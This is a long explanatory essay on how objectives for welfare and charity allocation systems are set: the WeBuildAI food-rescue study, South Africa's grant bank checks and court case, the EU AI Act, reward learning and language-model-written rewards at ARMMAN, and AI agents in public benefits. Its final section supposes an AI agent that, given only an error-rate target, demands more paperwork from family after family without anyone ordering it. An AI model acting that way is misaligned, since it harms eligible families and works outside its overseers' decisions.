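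The charity wanted an algorithm to help, but its staff were unsure how to weigh an organisation's need against the length of the drive. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let the people involved work this out. Three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors took part over a year. Each built a model of their own preferences:

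1. The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area served and the weeks since an organisation's last donation.
2. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. Software then found the weights β that best matched the answers, so that an organisation's score was β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈.
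3. Participants who continued also wrote a scoring rule by hand.
4. They compared the two models on 50 new questions and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

People's answers could depend on how the researchers asked. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote a rule, but short drives when she compared organisations, because the comparisons made her think of her daily work. She chose the model built from her comparisons.

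For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The Borda rule, a voting method, then turns the rankings into points. With m organisations, each ranking gives m − k points to the one in position k, and the organisations are ordered by their total points. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. These weights can decide who gets the food, as in a hypothetical choice between a church hall close to the donor and a shelter serving a poorer area, where everyone within a group agrees.

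| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points: hall | Points: shelter | Points: youth club |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Hall, club, shelter | 92 | 0 | 46 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter, club, hall | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter, hall, club | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter, club, hall | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | | **111** | 108 | 81 |

The hall wins, although every group except the staff put the shelter first. If each group had 25 votes, the shelter would win by 150 points to 75.

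The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed in 2018. The Gini index in the table is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | **42** |
| Donations going to the least-served half of organisations | About 5% | **About 20%** |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | **21.6%** |
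| Median distance | 6.15 miles | **5.5 miles** |

These results are simulated, and real organisations can turn down a donation. The researchers compared the algorithm only with dispatchers and random choice. An algorithm designed by the staff alone might have done as well, since much of the gain could come from considering every organisation each time instead of only the ones a busy dispatcher remembers.

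Other effects are easier to attribute to participation. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants trusted the algorithm and the charity more afterwards. Staff also discovered that they disagreed about which organisations to favour, and that volunteers minded long drives less than staff had assumed. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

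### Who had no vote, and what the charity uses now

The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Eight staff members at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. They had 3 votes each, while the three charity employees had about 15 each. All but one of the study's participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who described their education had a bachelor's degree.

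Professionals also stood in for affected people in Allegheny County, whose child-welfare tool scores families for risk. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds that the "external stakeholders" in the county's official account were caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. A caseworker may know a lot about families under investigation, but she isn't the one harmed when an investigation is needless.

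In 2019 the researchers still planned to test their system in the field. 412 Food Rescue now uses a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of work with the same lead researcher. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are nearby or haven't had a donation recently. The description mentions no votes by donors, volunteers or recipients.

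Distance and time since the last donation are the two factors staff weighted most heavily in the study. The other groups gave poverty, income and food access about as much weight. Food Rescue Hero says it left out local food insecurity because the data are patchy, but it doesn't explain why it left out poverty rates, which the study used. The objective in use therefore looks closer to the staff's than to the one the participants voted for. It may still be an improvement. Ridge, in *People over algorithms*, reports that the number of donations to the least-served quarter of sites has doubled since the launch, though she gives no comparison group.

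Even a binding vote covers only the options on the ballot. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can hold back distributive justice. A parent can rank five schools but can't use the ranking to say that the city should improve the worst one. Similarly, Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could influence a fraud model's inputs but could not stop the project. Asking people repeatedly and changing nothing also causes what *The Right to AI* (2025) calls "participation fatigue".

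### Publishing a formula, its weights or its reasons

People can't object to an objective that they don't know about. An agency can call itself transparent after publishing very different things, however.

| What the agency publishes | What a rejected applicant can learn |
|---|---|
| The equation and its list of traits | Her metal roof counted, but not by how much |
| The weights | How much the roof added, and whether her score is correct |
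| Error rates at each level of need | How often the formula misjudges people as poor as she is |
| Reasons for the target variable and cut-off | Who accepted those errors, and what they hoped to gain |

In the invented formula for cash grants, a metal roof has a weight of 0.25. An applicant who knows this can work out that her roof raised her predicted consumption by 28 per cent, but she can't tell from the weights how often the formula overestimates poor families' consumption. Even if the agency publishes that error rate, she won't know why officials accepted it.

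Agencies have one good argument for keeping weights secret, that applicants who knew them would hide whatever counts against them. The argument is weaker for roofs, which a visitor can see, than for radios, which are easy to hide. It doesn't apply to error rates or the reasons for decisions, because disclosing those doesn't help anyone cheat.

Publishing information may not be enough for outsiders to use it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers asked municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to map how a city's automated system affects people. They first took the participants through three preparatory stages, partly to familiarise them with the system and the city's algorithm register. The official who commissions and manages that system supplied the register's information about it, so critics who rely on a register may be relying on the account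 of the person they want to question.

### South Africa's automated bank checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for unemployed adults during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to about 8 million people aged 18 to 59 who have "insufficient means", which the rules define as less than 624 rand a month.

Applicants answer questions online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then checks their names against government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks their banks how much money came in that month. The regulations call this a "proxy means test", though unlike Kenya's, it doesn't estimate living standards from visible traits.

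Judge Twala (2025) explains in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that the bank check treated every deposit as income. A woman with no job who received R700 from her brother for a funeral would be over the threshold and lose that month's grant. The databases were also out of date and still listed people who had left a job or a course. The applicants in the case cited a university research unit's 2021 estimate that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 per cent.

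This was automated vetting, not machine learning, since Twala describes a comparison with a fixed threshold and a search for matching names rather than a model trained on past records. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) presents the case as a warning about AI, which is reasonable as long as nobody concludes that a learning system made these mistakes. People chose to count every deposit, and a model trained to predict deposits would have kept the same definition of need.

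### When an appeal can put things right

The government's lawyers told the courts that people wrongly refused the grant could appeal, much as the designers of Kenya's health premiums relied on appeals to correct overcharging. For an appeal to correct the effects of a biased objective, four things have to be true:

- The person has had notice of the decision and of the information behind it.
- She knows enough about the rule to see what is wrong.
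- She has time to appeal, and can manage without the money while she waits.
- The reviewer can accept new evidence and overrule the score.

South Africa's rules allowed 90 days for an appeal to an independent tribunal, but barred any evidence that the applicant had not supplied at the start. The woman whose brother had sent her money for a funeral couldn't show the tribunal why he had sent it. In court, the government conceded that this process was too narrow.

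Because people couldn't submit new evidence on appeal, a high rejection rate wouldn't prove that most appeals were groundless. Appeal figures also leave out people who never appealed. People had to apply and appeal online, so those without a phone or data needed help to do either. When stricter rules took effect in April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million in a month. Those who didn't apply had no decision to appeal. An agency could interview random samples of rejected applicants and of eligible people who never applied to learn who its appeals process reaches.

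A successful appeal changes one person's result but not the rule. A thousand successful appeals over money from relatives that was counted as income would be good evidence that deposits are a poor measure of income, but only if someone counts the appeals and reports the total to the officials who write the rule.

### What the High Court decided

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants began their case in July 2023. The Institute for Economic Justice says that 79 grant applicants gave affidavits. On 23 January 2025 Twala ruled largely in their favour:

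- "Income" means regular money from work or investments, and "financial support" means support that a person has a right to, so occasional gifts and loans don't count.
- The database and bank checks were unreasonable and unfair, and the bank check violated the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance.
- The government had no good reason to accept only online applications.
- By letting inflation erode the grant and the income threshold, the government had breached its duty to improve access to social assistance over time.

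He sided with the government on one point, finding nothing wrong with asking applicants about gifts and other money they had received.

Twala also found that officials kept using the bank check to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people fell below the R624 income threshold but budgeted for 10.5 million. On Twala's view, the system's real objective was to stay within a spending limit, although the written rule promised help to everyone below the threshold.

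He relied on an earlier Constitutional Court judgment, *Mazibuko*, which requires a government challenged over social rights to disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and its reasons for choosing a policy. This is more than most agencies publish voluntarily. But he declined to set the size of the grant, since judges are not experts in budgeting, and left the government to plan the increases.

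### The government's appeal

The Treasury objects that Twala treated the grant as a general programme against poverty and assumed that the state should have budgeted for about 18 million people, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, and GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* describes the main arguments. The Treasury's lawyer said that the changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year and that the High Court had paid too little attention to the separation of powers. SASSA's lawyer said that replacing automated checks with human ones for 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis".

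Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, replied that the government was quoting the highest possible costs. The R20 increase in 2024 cost about R2 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of spending on social grants. He accepted that a government may want to limit the number of recipients, but argued that it should do so openly, by changing who qualifies.

The judges had not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant to March 2028, and a permanent replacement is on hold until the judgment. The bank checks were still running at the August hearing. By then, a person wrongly refused every month since the case began would have lost about R14,000, and a ruling in her favour would not by itself return the money.

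### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Before using such a system, an agency must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights. It must register its use of the system, assign competent people to oversee it and tell those affected that it is being used. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the system played. The Act doesn't require the agency to publish its weights or give recipients a vote.

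The Act came into force in August 2024, with most of these duties set to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an agency has to check both the original text and the amended timetable. The original Act allows older systems in public use until 2 August 2030 to comply.

A check like South Africa's would probably fall outside the Act, whose definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, covers both AI and rule-based software. It restricts fully automated decisions and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must be able to understand how their data led to the result, so handing over a complex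 formula is not enough.

### The case for leaving it to elected officials

A serious argument against giving recipients or judges more power over objectives is that it can weaken accountability. A minister has to answer to everyone, including taxpayers and people who need a different service, and voters can remove a minister if an allocation turns out badly. The 23 participants in Pittsburgh, whose preference models were averaged, answered to nobody. Officials can also use a consultation as cover, by pointing to the people they consulted when someone objects to the result.

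This argument is strongest for the size of the budget and for choices between groups with competing claims. It is much weaker for deciding whether a deposit from a brother counts as income, because recipients know things about such payments that aren't in a ministry's data. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think an organisation can design an algorithm alone when it already has a legitimate measure of success, such as the shortest drive, but that participation is worthwhile when trust matters or the staff don't know how to balance two aims.

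The argument also assumes that elected officials have made the choice and that voters can see it. If Twala is right, South Africa's voters could see the R624 threshold but not the decision to use the checks to keep eligible people out. Anyone who wants ministers to be accountable for an objective should therefore support Brickhill's demand for open criteria. A minister who consults recipients can still take responsibility for the decision by publishing what they asked for, what she refused and why.

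## Handing the objective to a more autonomous system

In the programmes described so far, people wrote down the objective, even if they gave it little thought. Newer AI systems can do some of that work. A system can learn a reward function from staff's past choices, write one from a plain English instruction, or allocate places itself without one.

| What the system does | What people still decide | What the system settles |
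|---|---|---|
| Learns the reward from staff's choices | Which groups should get more, and whether to accept the result | How much each person's gain counts, and how to share places within a group |
| Writes the reward from an instruction | The wording of the instruction | Who belongs to the favoured group, how strongly to favour it and who loses out |
| Allocates by its own judgement | The task and the number of places | Every welfare weight, possibly a different one in each case |

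Researchers have tested learned and written rewards on records from ARMMAN, the Indian charity whose SAHELI system used a restless bandit to choose which mothers to phone. All of these tests were simulations and did not determine whom ARMMAN called.

### Learning from a manager's choices

ARMMAN scores a mother's risk from 0 to 3, with a point each for little schooling, low income and not owning a phone. Its staff told researchers that the restless bandit was giving similar priority to women at very different levels of risk. In *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to let staff change this without choosing the numbers in a reward function themselves.

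They used inverse reinforcement learning. A planner normally starts with a reward and works out what to do, whereas this method starts with an expert's choices and works out which reward would explain them. The audit of PROGRESA inferred weights from a ranking in much the same way, but here the system goes on to use the weights. No manager can choose calls for thousands of women by hand, so the method needs only one general instruction:

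1. The manager sees a summary of who got calls over the past ten weeks and gives an instruction, such as "move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3".
2. Software rewrites the ten weeks of records as if staff had followed it, choosing at random which women in each group lose or gain a call.
3. It searches for the rewards R that make the rewritten calls most likely.
4. It simulates the next ten weeks under those rewards, and the manager accepts the result or gives another instruction.

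The third step solves:

maximise over R: sum of log P(aᵢₜ | sₜ, R) over all women i and weeks t

Here aᵢₜ records whether woman i gets a call in week t of the rewritten records, and sₜ records who was listening that week.

Suppose the rewritten records show a call going to a high-risk woman whose chance of listening would rise by 0.1, instead of to a low-risk woman whose chance would rise by 0.4. If the software looks one week ahead, the weights that best explain this choice count the high-risk woman's listening more than four times as much. The manager never named that figure and may not agree with it. ARMMAN thought high-risk women had more to gain from the calls, which is a belief about effects. Because the software already uses its own estimates of effects, it turns that belief into a welfare weight.

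Jain and colleagues tested the method on records of 2,127 women in Mumbai, with 71 calls to give out each week. They compared it with a handwritten reward that gave one point when a high-risk woman listened and 0.3 for a low-risk woman whether she listened or not. Under the handwritten reward, 388 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of ever getting a call, because the planner kept choosing those whose listening would rise most. The learned reward reduced that number to 7.

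That is a big improvement, but it probably owes a lot to the random choice in the second step. The rewritten records give all high-risk women equal priority, and the learned reward reproduces that pattern. ARMMAN wanted an even spread in this case. A manager who wanted to prioritize the high-risk women who would gain most from the calls would have to know that the software was set up for an even spread instead.

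The new rewards also shifted calls much more than they changed listening. When the instruction favoured women with little schooling who didn't own their phones, calls to women without their own phones rose by 54 per cent, but their listening rose by only 1 per cent. A manager who saw only the increase in calls might overestimate how much the change had helped these women.

### Turning a sentence into code

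A health worker might find it easier to say what she wants than to correct ten weeks of calls. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to interpret such requests. The model was an early version of Google's Gemini.

In the Decision-Language Model, a language model takes an instruction and a list of the traits that ARMMAN records, and writes candidate reward functions, each a single line of code. Software then works out a calling plan for each candidate and simulates it. The language model gets a report of how much of the total listening came from each age, income and education group, and picks the candidate that seems to fit the instruction best. Another round then starts from that candidate.

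The researchers tried 16 instructions on simulated groups of 48 women, drawn from the records of 7,668. For each instruction they wrote their own "correct" reward, then scored plans on a scale where random calls get 0 and a plan based on the correct reward gets 1. Counting every mother equally, as SAHELI did, scored 0.57 on average. The language model's first attempts scored 0.87 and its revised ones 0.93.

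These are good scores, but they measure agreement with the researchers' own reading of each instruction. All 16 instructions asked for only a slight preference. Here is the researchers' reward for slightly favouring the oldest mothers, where s is 1 if a woman listened and 0 if she didn't:

R = 0.1 × s + 2 × s × (aged 51 to 60)

A week of listening by a woman in the favoured group earns 2.1 points and anyone else's earns 0.1, so a "slight" preference makes her count 21 times as much. In one example, the language model's revised reward made her count only 1.2 times as much. When the instruction was to slightly favour both the youngest and the oldest, it produced weights of 141 and 101 to one. (Hardly anyone has a baby after 50, so there is probably something wrong with these records or their labels. A health worker would be likely to spot this, but the automated loop has no step for it.)

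Code can also score highly while using the wrong traits. When the instruction was to favour women who don't own their phones, the revised code scored 0.97, but on average only 11 per cent of the traits it used were ones the researchers had used. Behari and colleagues suggest that, with a similarly vague instruction, the model may find other traits that tend to go with the intended ones. If so, a woman who doesn't own her phone and lacks the substitute trait loses the priority that the instruction was meant to give her.

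### Two readings of "favour low-income mothers"

Two of the 16 instructions were about low incomes. One mentioned the bottom 12.5 per cent of the income distribution, and the researchers interpreted it by favouring women with family incomes of up to 5,000 rupees a month, leaving out those recorded as having no income. The other mentioned "the absolute lowest earners", and they favoured everyone up to 10,000 rupees, including those with no income. In one small simulated sample, women earning up to 10,000 rupees accounted for 65 per cent of all listening, and those earning up to 5,000 for only 9 per cent.

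Suppose a manager types "favour low-income mothers" and there are two calls to make. Both rewards below give a favoured woman's listening a weight of 2.1 and anyone else's a weight of 0.1. Each woman's score is her weight multiplied by how much a call would raise her chance of listening next week.

| Woman | Monthly family income (rupees) | Rise in chance from a call | Score with a 5,000 cut-off | Score with a 10,000 cut-off |
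|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 4,000 | 0.10 | **0.210** | 0.210 |
| Nisha | 8,000 | 0.30 | 0.030 | **0.630** |
| Omana | 9,500 | 0.25 | 0.025 | **0.525** |
| Padma | 14,000 | 0.40 | **0.040** | 0.040 |

Meena and Padma get the calls with the lower cut-off, and Nisha and Omana get them with the higher one. The lower cut-off treats everyone above 5,000 rupees alike, so the second call goes to the best-off woman of the four, even though this cut-off sounds stricter.

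The strength of the preference matters as much as the cut-off. If Meena's listening counted only 1.2 times as much as anyone else's, the calls would go to Padma and Nisha, and the poorest woman would get none.

All three results come from reasonable readings of the same four words. Today's language models would probably write better code than the 2024 system did, but they would still have to pick a cut-off and a weight if nobody supplied them. A cautious system could ask the manager what she meant, or show her the names on each list.

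### When instructions conflict

Managers often want several things at once, such as more calls for low-income women and more for older women. The Decision-Language Model lets the language model decide how to balance these goals. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's choices were unpredictable. Sometimes it strongly favoured one group, and sometimes it passed over a candidate objective that would have been better for both.

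Their alternative uses the language model to write 20 candidate rewards but does not let it make the final choice. Software scores each candidate separately on each part of the instruction, then combines the scores with a rule the user picked in advance. The rules come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences. In this invented example, the gains are percentage increases in each group's listening.

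| Candidate reward | Gain for low-income women | Gain for older women | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | **21** | 20 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 18 | **72** | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 14 | 49 | **7** |

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the gains and picks A, the Nash rule maximises their product and picks B, and the egalitarian rule maximises the smaller gain and picks C. Somebody has to choose the rule, but that choice is now visible, and a charity's board could discuss it.

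The scores needn't be exact. Verma and colleagues prove that if every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen candidate is worse than the best one available by at most a fraction 1 − α², as measured by the chosen rule. If α is 0.9, the difference is at most 19 per cent.

The researchers tested the method in simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week. The women's traits and their behaviour without calls came from ARMMAN's records, but the researchers made up the effects of the calls because too few women had received calls to estimate those effects well. Whichever rule the user picked, the version that scored candidates by simulation did better than the Decision-Language Model, both for the two favoured groups combined and for the one that gained less.

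Favouring one group can also hurt people the instruction doesn't mention. In one test, prioritising low-income women reduced listening among highly educated women. The next table shows the results when the researchers asked each system to avoid such side effects. The last column measures how far listening shifted between groups that the instruction left out, so lower is better.

| Method | Total gain for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
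|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model chooses, with a written request to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Explicit rule chooses | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Explicit rule chooses, with side effects scored | **15.4%** | **0.099** |

Stating the request in words removed the benefit to the favoured groups and barely reduced the side effects. Scoring the side effects cut them by about two thirds. Oddly, the favoured groups also gained slightly more under the extra restriction, though that difference could be chance.

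With the explicit rule, people again choose how to balance groups. The language model still defines each group, including the cutoff for "low income," because the software scores candidates by simulation using a separate reward that the model has written for each part of the instruction.

### Language models as allocators

A language model can also allocate places directly, without anyone writing a reward. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 models allocate opportunities. Each model assigned maths and general-knowledge questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. The researchers treated each question as a job opportunity, so a smaller model that received more questions counted as better off.

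They measured inequality with the Gini index, here on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1. The return is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. The overall score for each test case is:

score = (1 − Gini) × return

The table compares three of the models with some simple rules. The figures are averages over 63 test cases.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
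|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest questions so far goes first | **0.959** | 38.9 | **36.5** |
| Rule: pick from those with the highest return | 0.250 | **122.2** | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put efficiency ahead of equality. All 20 distributed the questions less equally than random choice, and all got a higher return. But none got much more than half the return of the simple rule that favoured the best performers, and 15 scored below random choice overall. The models gave up a lot of equality for a modestly higher return, so some of the apparent preference for efficiency may just be poor allocation. Each model could see only the last three rounds in detail, which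 probably made it harder to allocate well.

The score is also an objective that somebody chose. Multiplying its two parts sensibly lowers the score of an allocator that neglects either one, but it also fixes how much return makes up for a given loss of equality. Judging by the averages, if the formula squared the return, the rule favouring the best performers would beat the rule favouring those with the fewest questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 would become the top model.

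The models were also easy to influence. Adding threats or temptations to their instructions made them share the questions more equally but somewhat less efficiently. Limiting the length of their answers had the opposite effect. Many people would welcome a more equal allocation, but a family's place on a waiting list shouldn't depend on how long a model's answers can be.

This test doesn't show that a language model would neglect poor families. It allocated questions, so missing out left no recipient hungry, and newer models have since replaced those tested. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compare models more closely with people. They gave models, including OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6-Terra, the same questions about dividing a pirates' treasure that 150 people had answered. In one question, there are four pirates, and one pirate's share is worth $73 to her out of a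 total of $236. Her share is proportional because it is more than a quarter of the total, but she may still envy another pirate's.

The models were stricter than people. The models nearly always accepted a division in which nobody envied anyone else. People accepted about half of the divisions that met only a weaker standard, while the most advanced models accepted almost none. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61 per cent of the time, less often than a much smaller model (67 per cent). People also disagreed with one another, so no model that gave one fixed answer to each question could have matched them all.

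The wording of the question mattered too. People judged their share fair 73 per cent of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, but only 31 per cent when asked whether they would rather swap. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the figure rose from 25 to 46 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that a system picks up a standard of fairness from how its task is posed, even if nobody states one.

This study asked models to judge their own share, whereas a benefits agency would ask them to judge between other people. It also left out need, merit and past disadvantage, which are the subject of most arguments about benefits. It shows that models' judgements of fairness can differ from people's, but it doesn't show whether a model would give a widow priority over a young couple.

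AllotNet, which Nowak designed for humanitarian aid, is one attempt to learn such judgements from people. Participants answer 27 dilemmas about who should get help, in any of six languages. Fitting a single reward to all their answers could average the views of different cultures into a rule that none of them holds, so the model keeps eight sets of weights and combines them according to a participant's circumstances. So far it has learned only from an invented population. The seven criteria it weighs are secret until August 2030, so that knowing them doesn't influence future participants. This secrecy makes sense for a research study, but an aid agency that used the model before then would struggle to explain its decisions to the people it turned down.

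### What agents may decide in public benefits

An AI agent carries out several steps of a task by itself, such as gathering records, comparing them and drafting a letter. By July 2026, US state governments were using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). The AI's role could be anything from reading a form to proposing a decision.

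Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the eligibility and benefit decisions in food assistance, with help from the states' tools, Blake reports. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce the state's error rate, and in August seven members of Congress objected that the technology was "relatively unproven".

South Africa's bank check already denies people a month's grant without anyone reviewing the case, although it only compares deposits with a threshold. A simple program can therefore have more power over a household than an advanced model whose suggestions go to a caseworker.

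Caseworkers may not have time to consider those suggestions. Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable in our industry or in government" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with "minimal privileges, minimal role". At the same event, a Customs and Border Protection official argued for keeping humans involved. Rojas was talking about IT, not about who gets benefits, but his department oversees food assistance, and federal support for states' costs of running that programme fell the same month.

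Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a day and ten reviewers can each check 32, for a total of 320 cases, or 3.2 per cent. If the agent makes the same mistake in 100 cases a day, a random sample of that size will contain about three of them. That may be enough for an alert reviewer to notice the pattern within days, but the other 97 or so families will still have the wrong decision unless somebody goes back through the records.

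Guidance for agencies is starting to appear. In August 2026 the Urban Institute, a US think tank, published *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for state and local governments. The guide recommends four principles: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. But a "clear purpose" such as helping low-income mothers can still leave the cut-off to the agent.

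Nowak points out that the European Union's AI Act applies its rules for benefit systems to a charity choosing among its own cases only if the charity acts for a public authority. A European counterpart of ARMMAN could probably let an agent set its priorities without the human oversight that the Act requires of public agencies.

Nowak's own rule allows AllotNet to build a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". This protects people from an automated refusal, but if the money runs out partway down the queue, everyone below that point gets nothing, even though nobody rejected them. The reviewer would have to be free to reorder the queue and have time to read all of it.

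### Faster steering and fewer checks

The best argument for having these systems do more of the work is that it could give programme staff more control. A health worker knows things about the women that the engineers don't, but under SAHELI she needed an engineer to change the code if she disagreed with the equal weights. With a system that writes rewards, she could describe the problem in a sentence and see a simulation of the result.

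A more autonomous system could also correct mistakes sooner, because changing an instruction takes minutes. Kenya's health insurer was still using its original formula more than a year after its own consultants called the formula inequitable. However, a better instruction wouldn't have given Kenya the new consumption data it needed.

A written reward can also be more transparent than what it replaces. A board member can read a line of code that counts one woman's listening 21 times as much as another's, and object to it. This applies only to systems that follow a written reward. If a language model judges each case directly, an auditor has to infer from many decisions how much weight it gives different people, and that weighting may change with the wording of the task.

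A manager who types an instruction is likely to believe she has set the objective. If she gets a plausible list of names, she has little reason to ask where the income cut-off is. An engineer who has to type in a number at least knows there is a number to choose. Instructions are also risky because they are easy to change. A new sentence can change who gets help as much as a new regulation would, without a vote or public notice.

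Programmes that use the same model will also tend to refuse the same families. Suppose 1,000 families with borderline claims each apply to three programmes, and each programme refuses 30 per cent of them. If the programmes decide independently, all three will refuse about 27 families. If they use the same model and it gives the same result for a family every time, all three will refuse 300. Each programme's refusal rate is the same in both cases, so no agency would see anything unusual in its own figures. Han and colleagues give a similar warning about systems that share one strict rule. Caseworkers can share prejudices too, but a family that meets an unsympathetic caseworker may get a different one next time.

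The more steps an agent handles, the fewer chances people have to object. If a state tries to lower its payment error rate by demanding more paperwork, an official has to order the change and caseworkers have to request the documents. Any of them might point out that eligible families are losing their food aid. An agent given only that target and the power to request documents could demand more paperwork one family at a time without anyone ordering it.
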